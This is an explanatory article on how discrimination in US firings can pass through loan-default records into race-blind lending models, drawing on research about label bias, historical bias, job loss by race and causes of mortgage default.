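# How biased training data encodes discrimination: unfair firing and loan default as examples

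## What does it mean for training data to carry discrimination?

Machine-learning models predict what people will do by finding patterns in the records of other people. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use them to estimate who will do a job well. The records come from a society that has often treated Black and white people differently. A model trained on them can reproduce that difference in its predictions, even if nobody who built it wanted that and it is not given anyone's race. Employers' records of firings and lenders' records of defaults show how this happens.

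Suppose a lender that wants to be fair removes race from its past loan records and trains a model on them to predict which new applicants will fail to repay, and the model then turns down Black applicants more often than white ones. Something similar happened at Upstart, a US company that uses AI to decide on student loans and their interest rates. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* reports that an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, found that Upstart's model used no stand-ins for race but still approved Black applicants less often.

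### The lender's model

The past loans are the model's *training data*, the past cases from which it learns to predict new ones. Each case has *features*, the pieces of information about a person that the model uses to make its prediction, such as income, occupation and existing debts. Each also has a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is *default*, a failure to repay as agreed. (*Delinquency* is the milder condition of being late with a payment. US lenders usually report it from 30 days past due, and 90 days is the common mark for serious delinquency.)

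*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a loan model as its running example. With records on 1,000 people, a team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model and keep 300 for a final test. The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the team picks the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. The test cases come from the same files as the training cases, so a good result means the model predicts the lender's records well, whatever may be wrong with them.

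A *race-blind model* does not get race as a feature, but it may still get a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about race without naming it. The usual example is the postcode, because many American neighbourhoods remain segregated. A feature acts as a proxy when it correlates with both race and the outcome, according to a Brookings report on the legal risks of such systems. Another Brookings report, *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, notes that a model completely blind to race could produce the same results as one that uses race to discriminate.

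Removing every proxy for race is hard because the features that correlate with race are often the most predictive. Evolv, which sold employers a tool for predicting which staff would quit, found that the distance between home and work was among its best predictors. It dropped the feature because residential segregation could make distance a proxy for race. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst (2015) described this case to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, and conceded that there is no obvious point at which a feature's correlation with race becomes worrying, or at which its usefulness excuses that correlation.

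Two more terms explain why the lender's model may look fair to the lender. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. Suppose that 6 in 100 white borrowers in the files defaulted, and 12 in 100 Black borrowers. *Calibration* means that among people with the same predicted risk, the same share has the outcome in every group. For example, if the model scores 100 Black applicants and 100 white applicants at 10%, about ten in each group go on to default. A lender can reasonably find this reassuring, because a score of 10% means the same thing for both groups.

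But if the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score in a group equals that group's base rate, so this model must give Black applicants an average predicted default risk of 12% and white applicants 6%. With a single cut-off for everyone, it will usually refuse a larger share of the Black applicants. The calculation doesn't take into account why the base rates differ.

### From a dismissal to a refusal

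One possible reason lies in the labour market, some distance from any bank. The suspected chain runs as follows:

1. An employer dismisses a Black worker whom it would have kept had the worker been white.
2. The worker's income falls, and savings, benefits or a new job do not fill the gap in time.
3. The worker misses payments on a loan.
4. The lender enters the loan in its files as a default.
5. A model that trains on those files picks up what the defaulters had in common, perhaps a short time in the current job, thin savings or certain postcodes.
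6. A new applicant with the same features gets a high predicted risk, and the lender refuses.

The person the lender refuses in the last step may not be the person the employer fired in the first. Someone who has never lost a job can share a postcode and a savings balance with people who have. The fourth step also leaves out the reason for a default. A borrower who defaulted because they were fired by a supervisor who disliked Black employees gets the same label in the training data as one who defaulted because they gambled, and no column records the difference.

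Each link is a factual claim that could turn out to be weak. Black workers might lose jobs more often for reasons that have little to do with unfair treatment. Most defaults might come from illness, divorce or borrowing too much. A model might use features unrelated to employment. Later sections test each link against evidence, starting with who gets fired, and work through the arithmetic of how the pattern reaches a race-blind model.

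### Why a dismissal record seldom shows whether there was cause

The first link is hard to study because American employers mostly do not have to justify a firing. Under the default rule, *at-will employment*, either side can end the job "at any time, for any reason", as long as the reason is legal, according to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025). Illegal reasons include race and retaliation against a worker who reports unsafe conditions. The rule may not cover workers who have a signed contract, a union's collective agreement or a public-sector job. State courts added more exceptions in the 1970s and 1980s to curb the worst abuses, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

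Montana is the only state that goes further. Employers there must justify dismissing a worker who has finished a probationary period, according to EBSCO's *At-will employment*. The article also lists the United States among the few countries that do not protect all employees from dismissal without warning or explanation.

A *dismissal without cause* is a firing that the worker's conduct or performance does not justify. It is legal in most of the country, but firing a worker for being Black is not. The personnel files for the two kinds of firing may look identical, with just a name, a date and the word "terminated", since employers who don't have to explain a firing have little need to record a reason. When a file does give a reason, it is the employer's own account, which a researcher looking for discrimination would want to check.

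### Wrong records and accurate ones

Dismissal files and loan files can both carry discrimination into a model, but they do it differently.

Suppose a company wants to predict which applicants will work well, so it trains a model on its past employees and labels those who were dismissed as bad workers. If a supervisor fired competent Black workers, the training data will include good workers labeled as bad. This is *label bias*: the recorded outcome misstates what it is meant to measure, and does so differently for different groups. Label bias can also arise without malice. Suresh and Guttag describe factory sites where managers count errors as a measure of work quality. If managers watch one site more closely than the others, they will find more errors there, even when the work is equally good. Barocas and Selbst write that "the computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground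 truth," so a model trained on such records has no way to discount them.

More data of the same kind does not help either. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many cases in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to pick laboratory technicians, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it underrates women. He also adds many more examples of women, but his model does not improve because the new ratings come from the same source.

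A worker is fired unfairly and, as a result, stops paying off a car loan, so the lender records a default. The record is accurate, but unfair treatment shaped the outcome it records. This is called *historical bias*. By Suresh and Guttag's definition, it arises even when the data are "perfectly measured and sampled".

Label bias can in principle be corrected, because somebody could test how well the dismissed employees worked and fix the file. The record of the car loan default contains no such error, since the lender did lose the money. A model that learned to ignore such defaults would predict losses less well, so lenders have a stronger defence than employers who rely on biased personnel files. Whether that defence is good enough is a separate moral and legal question.

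The line between historical bias and label bias is less firm than the examples suggest, because it depends on what the label is for. US hospitals used an algorithm to select patients for extra care by predicting each patient's future health spending. The spending records were accurate, but they were a poor measure of how sick people were, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Brookings reports that Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm recommended for extra care, compared with 46.5% under an unbiased version. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights classifies this case as historical bias. Label bias seems the better description, because the hospitals wanted to identify patients' need for care but the label recorded spending.

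The same argument can be applied to loan defaults. If a lender only wants to know whether the borrower repaid the loan, the default label is correct. But "creditworthiness" is a vaguer idea. If the lender treats a default as evidence that someone is careless or unreliable with money, the label is wrong for a person who defaulted after being unfairly fired.

Dismissal records can be accurate and still carry discrimination. Barocas and Selbst mention, in a footnote, workplaces so hostile to some employees that their work suffers. An honest assessment there would accurately record poor performance, but the hostility that caused it is unjust. Loan data can also have label bias, if a lender trains its model on its staff's past decisions instead of on repayment. Massachusetts accused the student lender Earnest of, among other failings, training its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".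 Earnest settled the case for $2.5 million in July 2025.

### Early statements of the idea

The best-known early account is *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Barocas and Selbst (2014), which the *California Law Review* published in 2016. They argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data. A model may inherit the prejudice of the people who made earlier decisions. It may also find a real and useful regularity that is itself an existing pattern of exclusion. Barocas and Selbst thought the resulting discrimination was almost always unintentional, which makes its source harder to find and to explain to a court.

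In their 2015 testimony, the same authors divided troublesome models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A model that learned from tainted assessments is not good enough, but the fault may be invisible because, without untainted data for comparison, standard validity tests will show good performance. A model that is too good has accurately learned inequalities that exist in the world. The two categories correspond closely, though not exactly, to label bias and historical bias.

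*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists six sources of harm, and a 2021 revision lists seven. The first is historical bias. Measurement bias covers badly chosen or badly measured features and labels, so it includes label bias. Representation bias arises when the training data contain too few people of some kind. Lenders have this problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The remaining sources concern how developers build and evaluate a model and how people use its output.

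The two authors connect historical bias with the "preexisting bias" that Friedman and Nissenbaum described in 1996, and they cite 2013 work by Calders and Žliobaitė on incorrect labels and skewed samples.

### Two legal terms

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

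A lender that leaves race out of its model, and does not deliberately choose features to stand in for race, has probably avoided disparate treatment. The model could still be challenged for disparate impact, but Barocas and Selbst saw early on that this doctrine might offer only limited protection. In employment cases, a company can defend a practice by showing that it predicts how people will perform, and these models are built to make such predictions.

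For credit, even disparate impact claims are now in dispute. The law firm Husch Blackwell reported that on April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not recognise disparate impact. The rule took effect in July and removed a standard that had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29. The centre published that announcement, and its lawyers are among those representing the plaintiffs.

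## Are Black workers in the United States fired more often, and is discrimination the cause?

In October 2026, 6.6% of the Black labour force in the United States was unemployed, compared with 3.7% of the white labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Black rate varies from month to month (it was 6.0% in August and 7.0% in September) but stays well above the white rate. In November 2025, the Bureau reported rates of 8.3% for Black workers and 3.9% for white workers.

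These figures do not show that employers fire Black workers more often. The bureau counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, or if they are waiting to be recalled from a layoff. A group can have high unemployment because its members lose jobs often or take a long time to find new ones. Suppose 1% of workers in each of two groups lose their jobs each month. If 25% of the unemployed in one group find work each month, and only 14% in the other, unemployment settles at about 3.8% in the first group and 6.7% in the second. That gap is close to the actual one between white and Black workers, even though the two groups in the example lose jobs at the same rate.

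Slower re-employment explains part of the unemployment gap between Black and white workers, since hiring experiments find that employers call back fewer Black applicants, but it does not seem to explain all of it. *The Boss Is Watching* (Cavounidis, Lang and Weinstein, 2023) cites earlier work by Lang and Lehmann showing that longer spells of unemployment cannot account for the full gap, so Black workers' spells of employment must be shorter too. The paper also cites an estimate, from data for 1985 and 1988, that young Black men with a high-school diploma stayed in a job about two-thirds as long as their white counterparts.

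### What each source of data can see

A job can end in several ways, and only some of them involve a judgement about the worker. A *layoff* happens because the employer needs fewer people, and researchers call a permanent layoff a *displacement*. A dismissal, with or without cause, singles out a worker. Workers also resign, sometimes because a supervisor has made the job unbearable.

| Data | Job losses it can see | What it cannot tell apart |
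|---|---|---|
| Headline unemployment rate | People now out of work and looking | Losing jobs often and searching for a long time |
| Displaced Worker Survey | Permanent layoffs because a plant closed, a position or shift ended, or work ran short | Genuine layoffs and layoffs used as a pretext |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) | Firings, layoffs, plant closings and resignations, as workers report them | Firings with cause and firings without |
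| Social Security earnings records | Departures from an employer followed by a large fall in pay | Firing, layoff and resignation |

None of these sources records whether the worker deserved to lose the job. Firings and layoffs are also hard to separate, because an employer that must cut ten jobs still chooses which ten people go, and can choose by performance, seniority or prejudice. Oyer and Schaefer (2000), cited by Cavounidis and colleagues, found evidence that employers moved from firings towards layoffs for Black men, relative to white men, after the Civil Rights Act of 1991 raised the expected cost of a discrimination lawsuit. A study that looks only at firings will therefore miss some that were labelled as layoffs, while a study of layoffs will include some of them.

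### Displacement

The longest series on layoffs comes from the Displaced Worker Survey, which the government adds to its monthly household survey every two years. In *Unequally Insecure*, Wrigley-Field and Seltzer (2020) used it to compare how often Black and white workers lost jobs between 1981 and 2017, and found a higher rate for Black workers in nearly every survey. Depending on the year, 6% to 17% of Black men reported a displacement in the previous three years, compared with 5% to 12% of white men. The ranges were 4% to 11% for Black women and 4% to 9% for white women.

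The racial gap in displacement has also grown, while the racial gaps in poverty and unemployment have narrowed. In the typical survey of the 1990s, Black men were 17% more likely than white men to report a displacement; in the 2010s they were 34% more likely. Among women, the gap rose from 18% to 27%. The Great Recession was especially hard on Black men without a college degree, 20% of whom reported a displacement in the 2010 survey. In the 2018 survey, Black men with a degree were more likely to report a displacement (6.2%) than white men without one (5.1%).

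Wrigley-Field and Seltzer tested whether Black workers lose their jobs more often than white workers because they work in riskier occupations. In the 1980s, differences in occupation accounted for most of the gap among women. From 2004 onwards, most of the gap for both sexes came from Black workers losing their jobs more often than white workers in the same occupation. The researchers also tested industry, public versus private employment, and four features of occupations: how routine they are, how easily firms could move them abroad, how much they pay, and how many of their workers are in large firms. None of these explained much of the gap in recent years.

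This rules out one simple explanation but does not establish discrimination, and Wrigley-Field and Seltzer present their study as descriptive. They compare occupations using six very broad groups, so a machine operator at a failing plant and one at a thriving plant count as having the same job. Anyone attributing the pattern to discrimination would also need to explain its exceptions. Among workers in their sixties, white women reported more displacements than Black women in most surveys, as did white men compared with Black men until the mid-2000s. In 2018, Black women in every age group reported fewer displacements than white women.

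### Who goes first in a downturn

"Last hired, first fired" is the more specific claim that employers let Black workers go first when business turns bad. *Last Hired, First Fired?* by Couch and Fairlie (2010) supports the "first fired" half. According to Wrigley-Field and Seltzer's summary of the findings, Black men are more likely than white men to move from work into unemployment during recessions, and their rate of doing so rises more sharply.

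Layoffs in order of seniority could fall more heavily on Black workers without any racial judgement at the moment of the layoff, because Black workers tend to have been in their jobs for less time. *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* (Quinby and Wettstein, 2025) provides a partial check, using Social Security records on men aged 28 to 45 who had worked for the same employer for five years before a recession. In all three recessions studied, 12% of the men who kept their jobs were Black. Among displaced men, the Black share was 15% in 1990–91, 17% in 2000–01 and 19% in 2008–09. Those shares imply that a Black man's odds of displacement were roughly 30%, 50% and 70% higher than a white man's, even though nobody in the sample was a recent hire.

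Social Security records don't show why someone left a job, so Quinby and Wettstein count a man as displaced if he left his employer and his change in earnings was among the worst quarter of all leavers. A man who was out of work for longer is more likely to meet that definition, so if Black men have more trouble finding their next job, some of the apparent gap in job loss is a gap in hiring. The pattern also does not appear among women.

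Hegarty (2025), in *Firm Heterogeneity and Racial Labor Market Disparities*, gives more reason for doubt. Black employment swings more with the economy than white employment. In the Great Recession, the share of Black adults in work fell by 4.5 percentage points, and the white share by 3.2. Hegarty used government payroll statistics from 2001 to 2019 to find out which employers were responsible. About three-quarters of the variation in the Black-white employment gap comes from large employers' Black workforces expanding and shrinking more than their white workforces. Only about 3% comes from Black workers being more likely to work for large employers, although those with at least 250 staff account for 69.4% of Black employment and 53.9% of white employment.

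An employer can shrink its workforce by firing people or by not replacing those who leave. To separate the two, Hegarty used a survey that follows the same people for three to four years. When a state's unemployment rate is one standard deviation higher, a Black worker's chance of having a job falls by 0.6 percentage points more than a white worker's. Hegarty finds a similar pattern in hiring but not in separations, meaning any end to a job. This suggests that the employment gap widens when unemployment rises mainly because employers hire fewer Black workers.

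That result seems to conflict with Couch and Fairlie's, but both can be right. Separations include resignations, which usually fall in a recession, and that fall could hide a rise in layoffs. Hegarty also tests whether the gap in separations *changes* with the economy. That test would not detect a constant gap, which would still send more Black workers into unemployment every year.

### Comparing workers of equal productivity

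All of these studies are open to the objection that employers know things about their workers that surveys do not record. If the Black workers in a sample were less productive on average, perhaps because of worse schooling, employers might let more of them go without treating anyone differently because of race.

*Quantifying Racial Disparities Using Consecutive Employment Spells* (Sorkin, 2025) addresses this by matching Black and white workers with long tenure and comparing matched pairs who lose their jobs in a mass layoff. Employers learn over time how productive a worker is, and workers gradually move towards employers that are more productive and less prejudiced. A long stay in a job therefore carries information about a worker's ability that questionnaires don't capture. The layoff ends both jobs for a reason that has little to do with either person, and both must start again with a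 new employer. Sorkin argues that differences in how they fare there are "not plausibly due to differences in productivity".

In the new jobs, the Black workers earn about 5% less than their white matches, or roughly a quarter of the racial earnings gap among long-tenure workers. They are also more likely to separate from the new employer. This is probably the best evidence that unequal treatment, and not just unequal skill, shortens Black workers' jobs, but it is indirect. A separation might be a resignation, perhaps prompted by the lower pay. The result also depends on tenure revealing productivity equally well for both groups, and workers with long tenure are not the most at risk of being fired. Sorkin used confidential Census Bureau data, which other researchers need permission to use.

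### How closer monitoring could sustain itself

If Black workers really are fired more often and differences in skill don't explain it, the simplest explanation is that some supervisors dislike Black workers. Cavounidis and colleagues propose another explanation, in which nobody is prejudiced and Black and white workers start out equally able, but employers still fire only Black workers.

In their model, a share *g* of workers in each group are good at every job. The rest are good at any particular job with probability *β*. Employers can see a worker's race but not which kind of worker they have hired, and workers can hide their past dismissals. An employer can pay to monitor a new worker until it learns whether the match is good. If the match is bad, the employer fires the worker, who looks for another job.

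In a simplified example, 100 white workers and 100 Black workers are new to the labor market. In each group, 50 suit every job and 50 suit half of all jobs. Employers do not monitor white workers. Of the 100 white hires, 75 are good matches, and the 25 bad matches keep their jobs because nobody finds out. The only white people looking for work are therefore newcomers, so an employer that hires one always has a 75% chance of a good match. In general this chance is *g* + (1 − *g*)*β*, where *g* is the share of new workers who suit every job and *β* is the share of jobs that the others suit.

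Now suppose that employers monitor every Black worker and fire the bad matches. The 50 who suit every job need one job each. The other 50 need two on average to find one that suits them. Settling all 100 people therefore takes 150 hires, of which 100 work out. An employer that hires a Black job-seeker has a 67% chance of a good match, or 1 / (*g* + (1 − *g*)/*β*) in general. Black workers are as able as white workers overall, but a larger share of Black job-seekers have been fired before.

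This difference gives employers a reason to keep monitoring Black hires more closely. Monitoring is worth more when a bad match is fairly likely, but enough workers must also turn out well for the firm to recoup the cost. If unemployed workers find jobs almost at once, monitoring is profitable when it costs less than the chance of a bad match, times the chance of a good one, times the loss a bad match would cause over time. If that loss is $10,000, the limit for white hires is 0.25 × 0.75 × $10,000, or $1,875. For Black hires it is 0.33 × 0.67 × $10,000, or about $2,200. If monitoring costs $2,000, an employer that cares only about profit will monitor its Black hires but not its white hires. It will then fire more Black workers, who return to the pool of job seekers, so the next employer will be right to suspect that a Black applicant is more likely to be a bad match.

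This cycle is hard to escape. Better schools for Black children would raise *g*, but employers would keep monitoring Black workers until they were considerably more skilled than white workers. A group could therefore enter the cycle when its schools were worse and stay in it after they had caught up. Black workers would not escape by seeking out employers that do not monitor, either. Those employers would offer them low wages because of the weak pool, so the most able Black workers prefer employers that will check their work and keep them.

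A firm that monitored only its Black employees would plainly break US civil rights law, but Cavounidis and colleagues argue that the cycle doesn't require any firm to do this. It continues if Black workers mostly apply to firms that monitor everyone and white workers mostly apply to firms that monitor no one.

In the model, every Black worker who is fired really was a bad match, so none of these firings is without cause. They are unfair because white workers who perform equally badly keep their jobs because no one checks their work. Personnel files would then contain accurate reports of poor work by Black employees but no reports of equally poor work by white employees. Suresh and Guttag described the same problem at the factory site that managers watched too closely.

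### Does the evidence fit the monitoring model?

Direct evidence on monitoring is scarce. Cavounidis and colleagues found one usable question, from a 1977 household survey, about how often a supervisor checked the respondent's work. Among about 1,100 people with no education beyond high school, 34.4% of white workers had their work checked several times a day. The figure was 6.2 percentage points higher for Black workers, after adjustment for occupation, industry, wages and other characteristics. This difference only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the researchers limited the sample to less-educated workers after finding weaker evidence in the full group. The answers also don't show whether the supervisor was judging ability or preventing slacking.

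Their main analyses use the NLSY79, which has followed 12,686 people who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. They looked at nearly 34,000 full-time jobs held by workers with at most a high-school education, and compared Black workers with workers who were neither Black nor Hispanic. The model predicts that Black workers will at first be more likely to be laid off or fired, but that the gap will close with seniority because those who remain have passed the test.

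The results broadly matched this prediction. Between six and eighteen months into a job, Black workers had a clearly higher risk of losing it, even after the researchers adjusted for education, age, region, occupation, industry and score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Most of the sample had taken this test of reading and mathematics when young. The gap shrank by about 40% at around eighteen months and became statistically negligible between three and eleven years. The results fitted the prediction slightly better when the researchers counted only firings.

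The model implies that the gap should be widest at the start of a job, but it was small or absent in the first six months and grew later. Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that white workers, who have better alternatives, may be more willing to try jobs that might quickly go wrong. They also admit that such explanations are easy to invent after the fact.

A second prediction is that if employers watch Black workers more closely, ability should matter more to whether a Black worker keeps the job. A test score ten percentile points higher was associated with a risk of layoff or firing about 5% lower for Black workers and a little over 1% lower for others, as predicted. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because test percentiles rank workers and do not measure their productivity. Ten points may represent a bigger difference in useful skill at one part of the scale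 than at another, and the average Black worker in the sample was at the 19th percentile, while the average non-Black worker was at the 42nd.

These tests support the claim that Black workers face extra risk of losing their jobs early on more strongly than the claim that monitoring is the reason. Ordinary prejudice could also make the gap shrink with seniority, because Black workers with hostile supervisors would lose their jobs early, and those still employed after several years would mostly have fairer supervisors.

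### Evidence on firing decisions themselves

Few studies examine firing decisions directly. According to Wrigley-Field and Seltzer, Zwerling and Silver (1992) found that Black federal employees had a higher risk of dismissal than very similar colleagues. This is striking because federal workers generally have more protection against arbitrary firing than private ones. But the finding is more than thirty years old, and workers who look very similar on paper may differ in ways their supervisors can see.

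Byron (2010) read discrimination cases that the Ohio Civil Rights Commission had verified between 1986 and 2003. Wrigley-Field and Seltzer report that some private employers in these cases had fired Black workers because of race and claimed to be cutting costs. Verified cases in the public sector more often involved promotions. The firing cases are the clearest examples of dismissal without cause, because the commission had examined the facts and rejected the employer's explanation. They cannot show how common such dismissals are, because they include only people who complained and could prove their case.

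### What would count against discrimination

Cavounidis and colleagues found that plant closings did not follow the pattern they saw for firings and layoffs. A supervisor can't single anyone out when a whole plant closes, so the difference suggests that Black workers lost jobs more often because of decisions about individuals rather than because of where they worked. But only about 850 jobs in their data ended in plant closings, too few to settle the matter.

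Workers' earnings after they lose their jobs could also show whether employers discriminate. If employers fire Black workers for lapses they would forgive in white workers, the Black workers who lose their jobs should be better at their work, on average, than the white workers who lose theirs, and should recover faster. Quinby and Wettstein raise this possibility but do not find a faster recovery in earnings. Ten years after losing their jobs, Black and white men had lost about the same proportion of their earnings, relative to men of their own race who had kept their jobs. Employers may have held everyone to the same standard, or the Black men who lost their jobs may have been better workers who then met discrimination when they looked for new ones.

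The case for discrimination would be much weaker if the gap disappeared among workers with the same employer, specific job, seniority and measured performance, or if a worker's risk of dismissal did not change when a manager of another race took over. But even equal performance ratings would be hard to interpret, because the supervisor who decides whom to fire often also writes the ratings.

There is good evidence that Black workers lose jobs more often, at least for men and for less-educated workers early in a job. It is reasonable to infer that unequal treatment causes part of the difference, based on Sorkin's matched workers, the federal dismissals, and the gaps that remain after adjusting for test scores and occupation. This research includes no national figure for how many Black workers lose their jobs without cause, and the Ohio cases are the only ones in which anyone checked whether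 there was cause.

The size of these gaps suggests that most Black workers who lost a job would have lost it even if their employers had treated everyone alike. In the NLSY79 sample, 23% of Black workers' jobs ended in a layoff or firing, compared with 21% of other workers' jobs. If discrimination caused the entire difference, it would account for about one in eleven of the Black workers' layoffs and firings. The same calculation for displacement among men in the 2010s gives about one in four. Discrimination could account for more than these shares, because employers who demand more of Black applicants will hire Black workers who would lose their jobs less often than their white colleagues if firing were fair.

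## How much loan default comes from losing a job?

Unfair firings can affect a lender's records only if people who lose their jobs then miss payments. In early research, economists compared mortgage defaults with regional unemployment rates and found only a weak relationship, because a regional rate is a poor guide to whether a particular borrower has a job. Researchers who follow individual households find a much stronger link. They also find many other causes of default, and job loss probably explains only a small part of the gap in missed payments between Black and white Americans.

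### Three explanations for mortgage default

Most research on why people default concerns mortgages. A borrower has *negative equity*, or is "underwater", if they owe more than the house is worth. Falling prices left about one in four US mortgage borrowers underwater in the Great Recession, and economists have three explanations for why such people stop paying:

1. **Strategic default.** The borrower can afford the payments but walks away because the house is worth less than the debt.
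2. **Cash-flow default.** A life event, such as job loss, illness or divorce, leaves the borrower short of money. This borrower would default even with positive equity.
3. **Double-trigger default.** The borrower defaults only because both things happen. The life event makes the payments hard to afford, and negative equity means that selling the house would not clear the debt.

A lost job plays no part in a strategic default, so the larger the share of defaults that are strategic, the smaller the share that unemployment can explain. Earlier studies estimated that 30% to 70% of defaults in the Great Recession were strategic. But life events such as job loss were hard to detect in those studies. Mortgage files usually record a borrower's income at the time of the application, not when the payments stop, so a default with no recorded life event may still have followed one.

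### Using borrowers with positive equity as a comparison

Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, avoided this problem. They linked the mortgage records of 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase customers to their bank accounts, and counted three missed payments as a default. They looked first at defaulters who had positive equity. Ganong and Noel assume that a life event caused these defaults, because negative equity couldn't have. (Owners with equity sometimes default because a house takes time to sell and people without a job find it hard to borrow against one.) The incomes of these defaulters fell sharply in the months before they defaulted. That fall shows how defaults caused by life events appear in bank data, even though the data miss many of the events themselves.

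The next step is to compare this fall in income with the fall among underwater defaulters. If the two are the same, life events were necessary for all the underwater defaults. If the incomes of underwater defaulters changed no more than those of underwater borrowers who kept paying, all the underwater defaults were strategic. A result between these two gives the share of underwater defaults for which life events were necessary. Suppose monthly income falls by an average of $1,000 among defaulters with equity and does not fall among underwater borrowers who keep paying. If it falls by $940 among underwater defaulters, life events were necessary for 94% of their defaults and the other 6% were strategic.

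The dollar amounts are invented, but 94% and 6% are Ganong and Noel's actual results. They then split the 94% into two groups by estimating how much negative equity raises the risk of default, using long-standing regional differences in how sharply house prices rise and fall. They concluded that life events alone caused 70% of underwater defaults, and that 24% required both a life event and negative equity. Eliminating negative equity would therefore have prevented 30% of these defaults, compared with 94% for eliminating life events.

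Ganong and Noel assume that nobody defaults without either negative equity or a life event. This assumption matters more than the precise percentages because it excludes borrowers who default simply because they are careless with money. If carelessness is equally common among defaulters with and without equity, the method will attribute careless defaults to life events. The results are therefore strong evidence that few people walk away from a house they can afford, but weaker evidence that every other defaulter had a life event.

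### Life events other than job loss

*What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2021) uses a more direct method, drawing on a government survey that asked borrowers what went wrong. Low, an economist at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, studied about 1,400 borrowers who had fallen at least 90 days behind, mostly between 2014 and 2018. Their answers could be matched to their loan records.

Of these defaulters, 92% said they had worried about their mortgage payments or had difficulty making them. Nearly all of that group blamed at least one of the nine causes the survey listed, including job loss, business failure, divorce, illness or death in the household, and a rise in the mortgage payment. Nearly two-thirds cited unexpected expenses, and 72% named at least two causes. By Low's estimate, about 4% of all the defaults were strategic, which is close to Ganong and Noel's figure.

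About 65% of the defaulters reported a layoff, unemployment, reduced hours or a significant fall in household income in the past couple of years. Among borrowers who lost their homes to foreclosure, health problems were a slightly more common cause than job loss, although only about 150 people in the sample had been through foreclosure.

People might invent hardships to hide that they chose to default, so Low checked credit records, which don't rely on what borrowers say. If many underwater borrowers were defaulting by choice, they should have been less likely than defaulters with equity to fall behind on other debts. But 86% of underwater defaulters were at least 60 days late on another debt, compared with 88% of defaulters with equity.

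### How many defaults come from unemployment?

Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, studied job loss using a national survey that follows the same families for decades. They counted a household as in default if it was at least 60 days behind on its mortgage. In their sample of 5,281 households from 2009 and 2011, 10.1% of households whose head had been unemployed at some point in the past year were in default, compared with 3.0% of other households. State unemployment rates, which earlier researchers had relied on, did not predict default in the same sample.

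Job loss and default could have a common cause, such as a person being unreliable both at work and with bills. To test this, Gerardi and colleagues counted only job losses from layoffs, plant closures, strikes and lockouts, and the result hardly changed. It also hardly changed when they adjusted for how often the person had been unemployed between 1994 and 2005. Neither test shows the effect of firings separately, but a worker fired without cause is comparable to a laid-off worker here because neither lost the job through bad conduct.

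Unemployment seems to have caused roughly an eighth to a fifth of the mortgage defaults in these figures, at a time when unemployment was unusually high. Households whose head had been unemployed made up about 23% of those in default, but some would have defaulted anyway. If such households had defaulted at the same 3.0% rate as everyone else, about 70% of their defaults, or 16% of all defaults, would not have happened. Adjusting for other differences between the households lowers the 16% to about 12%, while including unemployed spouses, without that adjustment, raises it to about 20%.

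That is much lower than Low's 65%, mainly because the 65% includes cuts in hours and any other large fall in income, and counts defaulters who had such a loss even if they would have defaulted anyway.

Losing a job makes default more likely but usually doesn't lead to it, even when the household has little savings. Gerardi and colleagues looked at households with an unemployed head and less than one month's mortgage payment in savings and investments, after subtracting unsecured debts. They found that 81% were up to date on the mortgage. Presumably these households borrowed, got help from relatives or cut their other spending.

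In the published version of the paper, Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2018) gave strategic default a bigger role. They estimated that 38% of defaulters could have paid the mortgage without cutting their other spending below the previous year's level. Low points out that this test misses new expenses. A family with a large medical bill this year may look able to pay if its needs are estimated from last year's spending. Since unexpected expenses contributed to so many defaults in Low's survey, the lower estimates of strategic default are more convincing.

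### Black households have less to fall back on

Someone who loses a job can live on unemployment insurance for a while, and then on savings. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* reports that in a 2025 survey, 61% of white adults said they had emergency savings to cover three months of expenses, compared with 38% of Black adults.

The gap is also large in liquid assets, which are money people can get at immediately, such as bank balances. According to Ganong, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Labor Income Shocks*, 58% of Black households hold less than two weeks' income in liquid assets, compared with 33% of white households. The median Black household has one-sixth of the liquid wealth of the median white household.

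*The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that Black households' total wealth, which includes homes and retirement accounts, also fell after 2022, while nearly every other group's rose. *Black Household Wealth Plummeted 25% In Three Years* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) put the Black median at $36,800 in 2025.

Ganong and colleagues tested how low savings affect a household's spending when its pay changes. They used bank records for nearly two million households, with race taken from voter registration in three states. Because a worker's pay can fall when the worker chooses to work less, they looked at pay changes that affected everyone at the same employer. When income fell by 10%, Black households cut their everyday spending by about 3.4% and white households by about 1.6%. Among households with similar liquid assets, the gap was about four-fifths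 smaller. The pattern was similar for spells of unemployment.

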